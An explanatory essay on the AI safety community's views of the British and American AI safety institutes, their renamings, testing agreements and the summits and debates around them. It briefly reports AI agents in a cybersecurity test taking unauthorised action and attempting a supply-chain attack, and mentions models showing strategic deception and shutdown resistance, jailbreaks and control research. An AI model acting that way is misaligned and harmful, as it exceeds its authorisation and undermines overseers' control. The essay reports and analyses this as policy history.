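# How the AI safety community has viewed the AI Safety Institutes and their renamings

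## The institutes, their changing names and the people who followed them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models and studies the harm they could do. It usually has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. Britain opened the first one in November 2023. The United States soon had its own, and a year later an international network linked ten such bodies. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and in the autumn of 2026 the American body changed its name again.

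These changes mattered a good deal to the AI safety and existential-risk community, a network of researchers, writers, funders and policy groups who think advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The network has no leader or membership list, and it overlaps with two older movements: the rationalists, who study how to reason well, and the effective altruists, who ask where money and working hours do the most good. Its members disagree about how likely disaster is, and the remedies they propose range from technical research inside AI companies to an outright ban on building machines much smarter than people.

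Much of the arguing happens in public. Readers can comment on posts and vote them up or down on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, and the EA Forum, its effective-altruist counterpart. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly newsletter that covers AI news almost item by item. Transformer covers AI policy and politics, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also publishes a newsletter.

People with these worries wanted civil servants to examine frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time, partly because very few organisations were testing them in 2023. Most of the testing went on inside the companies that had built the models, where nobody else could check the results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, gave this as a reason for the state to step in. It added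 that some tests need a government. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know how people build the weapon, and states keep that knowledge secret.

The paper's foreword also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Readers of LessWrong would have noticed the quotation, because Good's 1965 essay about machines that design better machines is one of the community's founding texts.

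### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to do harm. For example, a chatbot might help someone with no laboratory training make a nerve agent by guiding him through the steps where he would otherwise have failed. The model does what the user asks, and the intent to harm comes from him.

Loss of control is harm that arises because an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and nobody can correct or stop it. A similar but small and recoverable incident happened inside the British institute in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. The institute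 found out, disclosed the incident and tightened its systems. The community fears the same sort of behaviour in a system that deceives its operators, copies itself to other machines or works around attempts to intervene. The founding paper listed all of these abilities for testing.

Misuse and loss of control depend on some of the same capabilities. The ability to break into a computer network would help a criminal, and it would also help a model trying to escape its operators, so one test is relevant to both risks. Other tests are less transferable. Testing whether a chatbot refuses to explain nerve agents shows little about its own aims, and testing whether it lies to its operators shows little about how much it could help a terrorist. A government could therefore narrow an institute's work to misuse and still keep many, but not all, of the tests that matter for loss of control. Much of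 the later argument about the new names is about how many of those tests fall outside the narrower remit and whether anyone still works on them.

In 2023 the British government put both risks within the institute's scope, along with harms to society such as bias and manipulation. Its glossary defined "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, deliberate or accidental. It defined "AI security" more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, disruption or theft. By that definition, an "AI Security Institute" would have had a narrow remit. The ministers who chose the name in 2025 used "security" in a different sense, closer to national security and crime. But in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days after the change, the technology secretary told members that they must consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from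 malicious people (Kyle, 2025).

### What an institute does, and what it cannot do

An institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, which in both countries happens by agreement. In Britain, the leading companies pledged to give the institute's predecessor priority access to their models, and the government then sought the same for the institute. The American body signs written agreements. It had them with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Under the new agreements, a developer may supply a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security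 testing* notes. If a model refuses every dangerous question, testers learn little about what it could do once someone gets around the refusals.

Outsiders talk about pre-deployment testing more than any other part of the institutes' work. In *Our First Year*, published in November 2024, Ilott and Leung, then the British institute's director and chief technology officer, described its methods. Automated benchmarks ask a model hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. The most laborious method is the human uplift study, which resembles a drug trial. The institute gives AI to people such as novices or computer science undergraduates and measures whether it helps them complete a potentially harmful task. Staff combined these methods because no single test can determine how dangerous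 a model is. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year.

Testers also attack a model's safeguards, trying to get answers that its developer trained it to withhold. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes the institute trying this on publicly available models in April 2024 and finding that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, worked.

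The rest of the work is research and advice. The British institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. In August 2024 it began work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Loss of control was one of the main subjects. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments on what new models can do. Those briefings would have been hard to provide before the institute existed. Ian Hogarth, its chair, recalled that in June 2023 the whole science and technology department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later the institute had more than 30.

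The AI Security Institute has kept growing and now lists over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The American centre gets $10 million, about one-eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The two governments also give their institutes different tasks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the American centre, sets out the centre's tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. The list does not mention loss of control, whereas the British institute includes research on keeping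 control of misaligned systems among its current areas.

Neither body can block a release, so a developer can ship a model despite an alarming test result. The British founding paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that the institute could not publish all its findings because many contain sensitive material. They also reported a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to giving it the power and independence it needed. The institute still describes itself as a research organisation inside a government department.

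In Washington, a presidential order sets the limit. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking ability. The order states that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An institute in this position has influence only if companies keep cooperating and someone with power listens to it.

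### The names in order

| Country | Name | In use from | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | |
| Britain | Frontier AI Taskforce | later in 2023 | |
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | UK AISI |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 | UK AISI |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | 2023 | US AISI |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 3 June 2025 | CAISI |
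| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | autumn 2026 | CAISSI |

The British taskforce's original job was wider than testing. When it became the AI Safety Institute, its researchers and their safety work moved to the new body, while the department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building up British capabilities. Peter Kyle announced the 2025 renaming to the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced it the same day. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a widely used policy database, wrongly dates the change to January 2025. UK AISI kept its initials, so a reader who sees them in an old post has to check the date to know which name the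 writer meant.

The American institute's founding date is less clear than the date of its renaming. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a reference page with a machine-written summary, dates the founding to 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported on 4 June 2025 that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had announced the new name the day before. Official accounts differ a little on how much changed. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page says Lutnick planned to "reform" the agency, while NIST describes it as "re-established" under the new name.

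The exact day CAISSI took its third name is unclear, but the name was in use by 12 October 2026, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) appeared. It probably comes from an order of 29 September, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The name can mislead readers of LessWrong, where superintelligence means a machine far more capable than any human. Stanciuc points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that the order gave the new term the legal definition AI already had, so the name does not make CAISSI an office for preparing against such machines.

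By February 2026, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia, however, has an AI Safety Institute, and UK AISI signed an agreement with it in May 2026.

### How far the community's writing can be trusted

Nobody seems to have polled the AI safety community about the institutes or their renamings. The evidence for its members' views comes from what some of them chose to write in forum posts, comments, newsletters and statements by policy groups. People who write are not a representative sample of the community, and votes on a post reflect only the views of readers who chose to vote. Each opinion in these sources is therefore attributable only to the people or groups who signed it. Agreement among several posts may show that a view was common, but it can't establish what share of the community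 held it.

Some writers also had a stake in the institutes, which recruited from the same small community that was judging them. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she joined the British institute, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, published a post in October 2024 on why other technical people should join him there. The institute also funds outside research on making AI behave as intended through its Alignment Project, which by February 2026 had raised £27 million with its partners and chosen 60 projects. A researcher who hopes for a job or a grant has some reason to be kind about the institution that offers them. This does not prove bias, and people who have worked inside an institute often know things that its critics do not, but it helps to know which writers have these ties.

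When CAISI got its name, Americans for Responsible Innovation called on lawmakers to make sure it had "sufficient resources and authority". A policy group that wants Congress to fund an agency, and wants the Commerce Department to keep taking its calls, will probably not open by mocking the agency's new name. Such a group's public statement may be sincere and still leave out much of what its staff think. Forum commenters are freer to be rude, but they usually have less information because so many of the test results stay inside government.

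## Why many saw the institutes as a major policy win, and why some doubted it

By the end of 2023, people who feared an AI catastrophe could point to several gains from the past year. Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models, chaired by Ian Hogarth, who had warned that AI could lead to the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The leading companies had promised the taskforce access to their models, and the United States was setting up its own institute. People had been arguing over whether this was a victory since before either country's institute existed.

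### The argument over the first £100 million

Hauke Hillebrandt's 2023 LessWrong post, *UK PM*, discussed the UK AI taskforce's funding of roughly $125 million. The first announcement had stressed both safety and capabilities (making AI more powerful), but the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just said, "It'll be about safety". Hillebrandt wanted supporters to hold Sunak to this by quoting him and by writing opinion pieces that praised the spending and urged other countries to match it. He thought governments might then shame one another into funding safety research, as NATO members do over defence budgets.

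One sceptical commenter was baffled that anyone would celebrate. They thought Britain was paying to join an arms race, and called the word "safety" "mostly straightforward safety-washing", a way to make the spending look responsible without making anyone safer. The commenter had grounds for suspicion, because the government had promised that the taskforce would make Britain globally competitive in AI and was putting £900 million into computing power at the same time.

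Hillebrandt's best evidence was the people involved, including Hogarth, who had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Hogarth had also written that he would support "significant regulation by governments" and a plan to turn the AI companies into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. One reader checked a claim that Hogarth had cited LessWrong in his report on the state of AI, and found 10 to 15 of the forum's posts among the sources for its safety section.

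The sceptic admitted that the names were somewhat reassuring, but gave four reasons why people worried about extinction might join a project that made things worse. They might want power and reputation to use later, or hope to limit the damage. They might believe that speeding AI up a little was the mildest policy politicians would accept. Or they might favour speed, for instance because it would give others less time to do harm with AI. Hogarth's appointment was consistent with all four. The sceptic added that treating such appointments as endorsements had hurt people before, and made it harder to join a bad project to restrain it, because outsiders would see joining as approval. Another commenter pointed out that Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, had also shown awareness of AI risk.

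Hillebrandt agreed that the first announcement read like safety-washing, but thought "the path to a big policy win" was clearer here than in earlier attempts to control for-profit American companies. The downside also looked small, because even if the whole sum went into making AI more powerful, it would add only about half a percent to the $21 billion that investors had put into the leading AI companies that year.

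The sceptic was too pessimistic about where the money would go. The taskforce's researchers went on to test models and study their risks, while the science department kept the job of building up British capabilities. The warning about endorsements is harder to judge, because it was about what outsiders may infer from a hire, so a project turning out well doesn't refute it.

### Bletchley

Hogarth had to persuade researchers to take civil-service pay. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. After 18 weeks, by his count, his team had 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI research. He had also signed up Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive the people who train them.

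In November 2023 ministers, company heads and researchers met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Afterwards Hogarth claimed four breakthroughs:

- 28 countries and the EU, with China among them, had agreed that AI "poses significant risks".
- The leading companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release.
- The United States was launching a sister institute, and Britain had a partnership with Singapore.
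- South Korea and France would host further summits.

Zvi Mowshowitz went through the results line by line in *On the UK Summit* and was pleased on balance. "These are modest wins, but they are wins indeed," he wrote of Hogarth's list. He said that six months earlier he would have been thrilled to hear that governments would get this far. The language disappointed him. The declaration referred to "catastrophic" harm and to problems in controlling AI, but it did not mention extinction. Sunak, who had previously named existential risk as a priority, left it out of his closing speech. Mowshowitz presumed he did this to keep the consensus together.

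Others in the community disagreed about whether the summit had done enough. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had helped draw up a list of aims three months before the summit. He judged that it had met them, though he hoped regulation would come next. PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful systems, welcomed testing before release but said governments would eventually have to regulate models before companies trained them. Control AI, another campaign group, objected that nothing was said about extinction.

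Support also came from people who thought fears about AI were overblown. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, hoped the British institute would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations". Both camps welcomed measurement because each expected the results to prove it right. The institute therefore had broad support, but its supporters had not agreed on what it should do if a test went badly.

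In a remark that reads differently after the renamings, Mowshowitz also wrote that the public and many officials were coming round, but that the national security establishment had not bought in to "anything but threats of misuse by foreign adversaries".

### Irving's reasons for joining

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI* he wrote that good solutions to the technical problems probably exist but that researchers were finding them too slowly, and that every known method still needed important conceptual or experimental steps before anyone could rely on it. If the methods need more time, someone has to secure it, and he thought competing companies were badly placed to do so because the market constantly pushes them to put speed before caution. He wanted to show governments the risks so that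 they could coordinate on safer choices.

His second reason was that he thought one more person would make more difference in technical work close to policy. All safety work was short of staff, in his view, but this kind was even shorter, particularly of senior people. He asked many people whether he should go, and all but one said yes. He also said he felt some relief at leaving safety research inside a company, which can speed up AI as well as make it safer. He thought that tradeoff was often worth making, but it had made him uneasy.

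Irving was recruiting when he wrote this, so it is partly an advertisement. But he had given up a senior post at one of the leading companies, which is better evidence of belief than a forum comment. He spent most of his time at the institute on safety cases for loss of control.

### What Labour promised

The favourable case depended partly on what the government would do next. After Labour won the July 2024 election, an EA Forum post summarised British policy. The previous government had promised the institute around £700 million over seven years. Labour's manifesto had pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, had earlier gone further, arguing for a law requiring developers to share their test results with the institute.

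The contributor was cautious about all this because the calls for stricter rules were "so-far rhetorical", Kyle's idea had not resurfaced, and the King's Speech contained no AI bill despite widespread rumours of one. The findings in the institute's first technical report were not especially novel, but they showed that the government was learning to test models itself.

That caution was justified. The promised funding works out to £100 million a year, but the institute now lists £66 million. The institute is still part of a government department, and companies still give it access by agreement.

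### The Christiano appointment

The American institute's best-known hire, Paul Christiano, was more divisive. He had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models do what people intend. There he pioneered the now-standard technique of training a model on human judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing project became METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models. He also had well-known ties to effective altruism.

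In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists at NIST, which housed the institute, were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions, would compromise the agency's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources. Readers on the EA Forum noticed that it didn't say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people were threatening to leave.

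The Commerce Department appointed Christiano anyway (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). He was to design and run tests for AI abilities that bear on national security, and nobody quoted in the dispute seriously questioned his competence. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also sympathised with scientists used to careful measurement whose agency now had to build tests for "hypothetical risks".

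However many people were ready to resign, the connection to effective altruism had become a political liability. In December 2023, members of Congress from both parties had already complained about how NIST was awarding research grants, after it considered one for RAND, a think tank with its own ties to effective altruism. When Christiano was appointed, the technology site Slashdot ran the headline *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, though he was head of AI safety and Elizabeth Kelly was the director. The 2023 sceptic had worried that insiders would give a bad project credibility, but in Washington their reputation could hurt the project instead.

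LessWrong readers mostly welcomed the news in *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI*, but several doubted that NIST was the right home for the institute. One argued that NIST writes standards for well-established sciences, and that nobody yet had a settled science of testing AI for danger. Another recalled that a NIST rule on cryptography had made an open-source library less secure, because only a prebuilt version could be certified and users had to trust that its author had not hidden a back door in it. A defender replied that groups such as METR could invent the tests and NIST could then turn them into standards.

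Two years later, commenters returned to the thread to say that little had come of it in public. One wrote that the job didn't seem to suit Christiano's strengths, but acknowledged that policy moves slowly. Public silence is weak evidence about an official whose work concerns national security, but it meant the community could no longer learn much from one of its most respected researchers.

### Could a voluntary tester change anything?

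A more serious objection than those about staffing was that if companies can decline tests or ignore the results, an institute may do more for their reputations than for anyone's safety. One commenter on the Christiano thread also feared that political leaders would see government support for testing as "enough" for now.

The first evidence on access looked bad. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model on the market, without letting the institute test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should answer only to American rules. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*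 took this as a strong signal that companies would not keep safety promises that got in the way of business, and called for legally binding ones. That May, the table of contents of Mowshowitz's *AI #63* included the line "Major labs fail to honor their commitments."

Readers then asked what the companies had promised. At Bletchley, Sunak had announced that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release, but nobody could find a text in which a named company promised to hand over its next model. The Center for AI Safety rewrote its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully. One LessWrong commenter had heard privately, from people at the institute and at one of the companies, that Politico was wrong and DeepMind was not the only one sharing. Others replied that the companies must have known what officials believed and could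 have corrected them. Outsiders still can't settle who was right. But even if every company acted in good faith, a testing scheme is weak if nobody can produce its terms six months later.

In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking the companies' safety practices, found one recent public case of a developer giving an outside evaluator access to a model before release. DeepMind had shared a model with the British institute, but he called the sharing minimal. He also warned against counting the experts whom companies often invited to probe a model for about ten hours each, because a proper evaluation team might have spent 10,000 hours building its tests. A commenter with inside knowledge of METR's work with Anthropic attributed some of the difficulty to an overhaul of computer systems and to two fast-growing teams whose points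 of contact kept changing. Stein-Perlman corrected the post after another reader pointed out that DeepMind had given outside groups weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them switch off its safety filters.

Access improved later in 2024. The AI Security Institute reported that it had done "several pre-deployment tests" and had begun joint testing with the Americans. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported that the American institute's August agreements with the two companies covered new models before and after release. In Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile of him, Irving said that government pressure had so far led many companies to cooperate. So the strongest version of the objection, that companies would give a voluntary tester nothing, was wrong.

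The claim about legitimacy is harder to check. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all praised the British institute when it opened, but they would probably have done so whether they valued its work or just liked the publicity. The doubters did not identify a law that failed because an institute existed.

Defenders of the institutes replied that governments had to be able to test models before they could regulate them. In October 2023 Sunak asked how a government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", and said Britain would first build the ability to test models itself. One LessWrong reader dismissed the speech as lip service to safety. But the practical point was sound, because a department that employed one AI researcher in June 2023 could not have written or enforced a competent testing law that summer.

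Stein-Perlman partly agreed. He knew of no existing test good enough to force on the companies, but he thought evaluators could build such tests if governments showed they wanted them. He also doubted that companies would let a meaningful outside test block a release unless forced to. In his view, legislators who waited for better tests could wait a long time, because the prospect of a law would help get them built.

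The reply that expertise has to come before rules also gets weaker each year that the rules don't follow. In September 2026 Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then the institute had more than 100 technical staff, so a lack of expertise could no longer explain why Britain had no law requiring the test.

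## How writers read the 2025 renamings

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, took "safety" out of the British institute's name in February 2025, when the institute still had no power to demand a model from anyone. He explained the change in a press release and a speech on 14 February, then in a letter and a statement to Parliament ten days later. Each time he named much the same dangers (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse) and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the letter, to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with those subjects elsewhere.

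Peter Kyle's accounts differed on loss of control. The UK government's press release did not mention it, but in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, a speech he gave the same day, Kyle said the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He said that losing control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". By 24 February he had gone back to milder language about risks from the models themselves, though his statement did call the institute "critical to this mission".

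Kyle also told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That was only partly true, since the founding paper had included bias among the harms to study. For comparison, SC Magazine UK's *More Than a Name* quoted the original announcement, which had promised to examine new kinds of AI and find out what each model could do, whoever was using it. The institute most clearly cut its work on social harms. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* relayed Politico's comparison of the old and new versions of the institute's website, which found that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience" and a reference to "unequal outcomes" had gone.

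### Lutnick's six tasks

In Washington, Howard Lutnick's announcement of 3 June 2025 was more combative. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He then gave the renamed centre, CAISI, six tasks that were largely about national security. CAISI was to test for "demonstrable" risks and resist foreign regulation, both still among its duties. It was also to write security guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, secure American dominance of international standards, and develop tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It would assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems, but would search only adversaries' systems for security flaws and malign foreign influence, including backdoors, which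 are hidden ways to make a system misbehave.

Much of this had already been part of the old institute's agreements with developers and of Paul Christiano's job there. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the former office as defining AI's risks and giving guidance on reducing them. It predicted that testing and guidance would continue, with more attention to AI's commercial potential. The international work had changed more. The old institute had tested models jointly with the British, and the new one was also supposed to protect American companies from other countries' rules.

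The list did not name loss of control, but it began with "such as", so it did not exclude other risks. Still, "demonstrable" is an awkward test for loss of control, which people hope to prevent before anyone can demonstrate it.

### The Paris summit

Both renamings followed a change of political mood that was evident at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French hosts of this summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, had also dropped "safety" from its title. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet described the summit in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", whereas the British institute's founding paper had quoted I. J. Good fifteen months earlier on taking science fiction seriously. The organisers also sidelined the hundred scientists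 who had written the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review initiated by the earlier summits.

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Two days later, Axios reported Britain's plan to rename its institute and linked it to Vance's speech.

Writers who feared catastrophe disagreed about how bad this was. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz called Vance's position "absolute madness" and thought hopes for international coordination were collapsing. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, was calmer. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he agreed with Vance that excessive regulation was a problem, especially in Europe, but disagreed that calls for safety rules were mainly a ploy by big technology companies.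 He expected the mood to turn again, as it had every year since 2022.

Both men were glad that Britain and the United States had refused to sign the summit's declaration, because the declaration left out the dangers they cared about most. Others doubted the motive for refusing. Mowshowitz quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who wrote that Britain's only coherent policy was "not doing anything that might annoy the Americans". Kyle announced the British institute's new name three days after the summit closed.

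### Writers who welcomed or accepted the change

Few writers welcomed the renamings outright. Transformer welcomed the British one on the day it was announced, although it said readers should "primarily" see it as an attempt to please Trump. It still thought the change was right, and argued that the institute was refocusing on catastrophic and existential risks, contrary to claims that Britain had turned away from them.

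In 2023 there had been great pressure to treat bias and ethics as part of "AI safety". Transformer thought those issues mattered but had no political future for the time being. If one package covered both bias and bioweapons, it argued, Republicans who disliked the first part would vote down all of it. A government that wanted broad agreement on preventing catastrophe should therefore deal with catastrophe separately, under a name that did not put off half the politicians. Transformer expected other governments to follow, and the US did so within four months.

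This explains why a government might drop bias from the institute's remit. It does less to explain why the word "safety" was dropped too, because Kyle could have narrowed the remit and kept the old name. Transformer said the word had picked up too many associations to be worth defending. There is some support for this in Congress, where a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed replacing the American institute with a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". The bill cleared its committee in 2024, so politicians had wanted a different name before Trump returned to office.

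The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted the British change without praising it. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that the work had to continue whatever the "title above the door". He added that safety and security go together, since nobody can be secure when AI is unsafe. He was warmer about CAISI in June, when the group quoted him as saying that the institute's "core mission" would continue and that its survival under a new name reflected bipartisan support.

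Campos and Touzet had another reason to be hopeful about Britain, which was still funding the renamed institute after refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration. They suggested that it might be trying to defend what the Bletchley summit had begun.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a group concerned mainly with present harms, warned instead against "superficial scrutiny" that would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready (Khlaaf, 2025).

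### The aeroplane and the pilot

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, voiced concern on the day Kyle spoke. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) began by distinguishing the two terms. It said that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an attacker. For example, aviation safety is about whether the aircraft works, while airport security is about who might want to blow it up.

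The group wrote that the dangers the British government had listed, which were biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, all have a "clear perpetrator". It compared looking only at misuse to "ignoring the safety of an airplane" and worrying only about the pilot. The list left out harm from systems that malfunction on their own, although AI models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. People would probably hand more decisions to such systems. If one then malfunctioned while running a water supply, a power grid or a weapon, the results could be devastating, and there might be no criminal to catch.

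The comparison does not match what Kyle said in Munich, where he included loss of human control among the subjects his scientists were studying. It would suit an institute that studied only misuse. The Center for AI Policy's list of dangers closely matches the press release, and a reader who had seen only the release would have had good reason to be alarmed.

The group also worried about unreliability, which the British texts address more vaguely. A model could mismanage a reservoir because its training data contained no droughts, without having hidden aims or resisting anyone. Kyle mentioned critical infrastructure when he spoke of risks from the models themselves, but he was talking about systems that act without human direction. He did not clearly give the institute the job of checking whether ordinary AI products work.

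The alarm fits the American announcement better, though the group wrote its piece almost four months earlier. It had said that copying Britain's new name would be "fine" if the American institute kept studying both misuse and the technical risks within AI systems. Lutnick listed misuse but left unclear whether the institute would still study those technical risks. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that CAISI would do "much of the same work", but also cited the journalist Garrison Lovely's observation that loss of control was missing.

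### Mowshowitz's unanswered question

Mowshowitz had criticised Vance harshly, but in his newsletter that week he wrote that it was hard to tell whether the change to CAISI was a huge disaster or "a tactical renaming to calm certain people down". He thought the centre might at worst become an "anti-AISI" that fought any attempt to make AI secure, and that the name might at best be a meaningless gesture to people like the Republican senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI.

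He tried to settle the matter by looking at the tasks rather than the tone. The wording was all about innovation, but he found the underlying actions "remarkably similar" to what the institute was already doing. Even the ambition for America to set international standards was old. The only difference he saw was that America might now try to do this without actually setting any standards, and he didn't think that would persuade other countries to change theirs.

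He thought the search for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" was excellent, and asked why CAISI would do it only for adversaries' systems. An American model could have a security flaw, and an American company could put in a backdoor. Even if every American model were clean, a check would give people confidence in them.

Mowshowitz wanted CAISI, at a minimum, to test American models after their release, in addition to the voluntary tests before it. He expected the reply that testing of American companies had to stay voluntary, or the country would lose to China. He argued that CAISI could not stop the Chinese developer DeepSeek from releasing a model either, but still planned to examine foreign models once they were out. Such testing requires nobody's permission, so CAISI could do the same with American models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.

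He also allowed that Lutnick and his staff might know all this and have chosen the wording because it sounded patriotic. If so, he was content for them to carry on.

Lutnick's text partly supports that explanation. He opened by promising to find "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", and Carson praised CAISI for covering both domestic and foreign models. But the only listed task that mentions covert behaviour is limited to adversaries' systems. That task comes closest to covering loss of control, because a model that deceived its own developer would be behaving covertly. Kyle, by contrast, had told the British institute to test models "wherever they come from".

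Mowshowitz's remedy also has limits. A tester who waits for the release can't prevent harm in the first days after it. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, the tester also sees only what a customer sees, unless the company helps.

### What the disagreement turned on

Part of the dispute was about whether "security" can include loss of control. The Center for AI Policy thought the word implied an attacker. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, took a broader view when the name changed. "It's not just bad actors that might use AI to threaten our security," he said in a comment that Transformer quoted, and he gave control of very advanced systems as an example.

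The institute's research gives Hogarth's view some support. Geoffrey Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that its early work on controlling AI systems used games in which researchers simulated defences and then attacked them. Security staff already know how to plan for a spy inside the building, and a model that deceives its operators is a similar problem. The word "security" fits accidents less well, because an accident, such as one caused by a badly trained model in a power station, involves no attacker.

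Writers also disagreed about whether a new name gives an institute political protection. Transformer thought it would help, and there are signs that the word "safety" mattered in Washington. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported a planned name that still included the word. A draft press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Within a week "safety" had been dropped from the name, so someone in the administration probably thought it worth removing.

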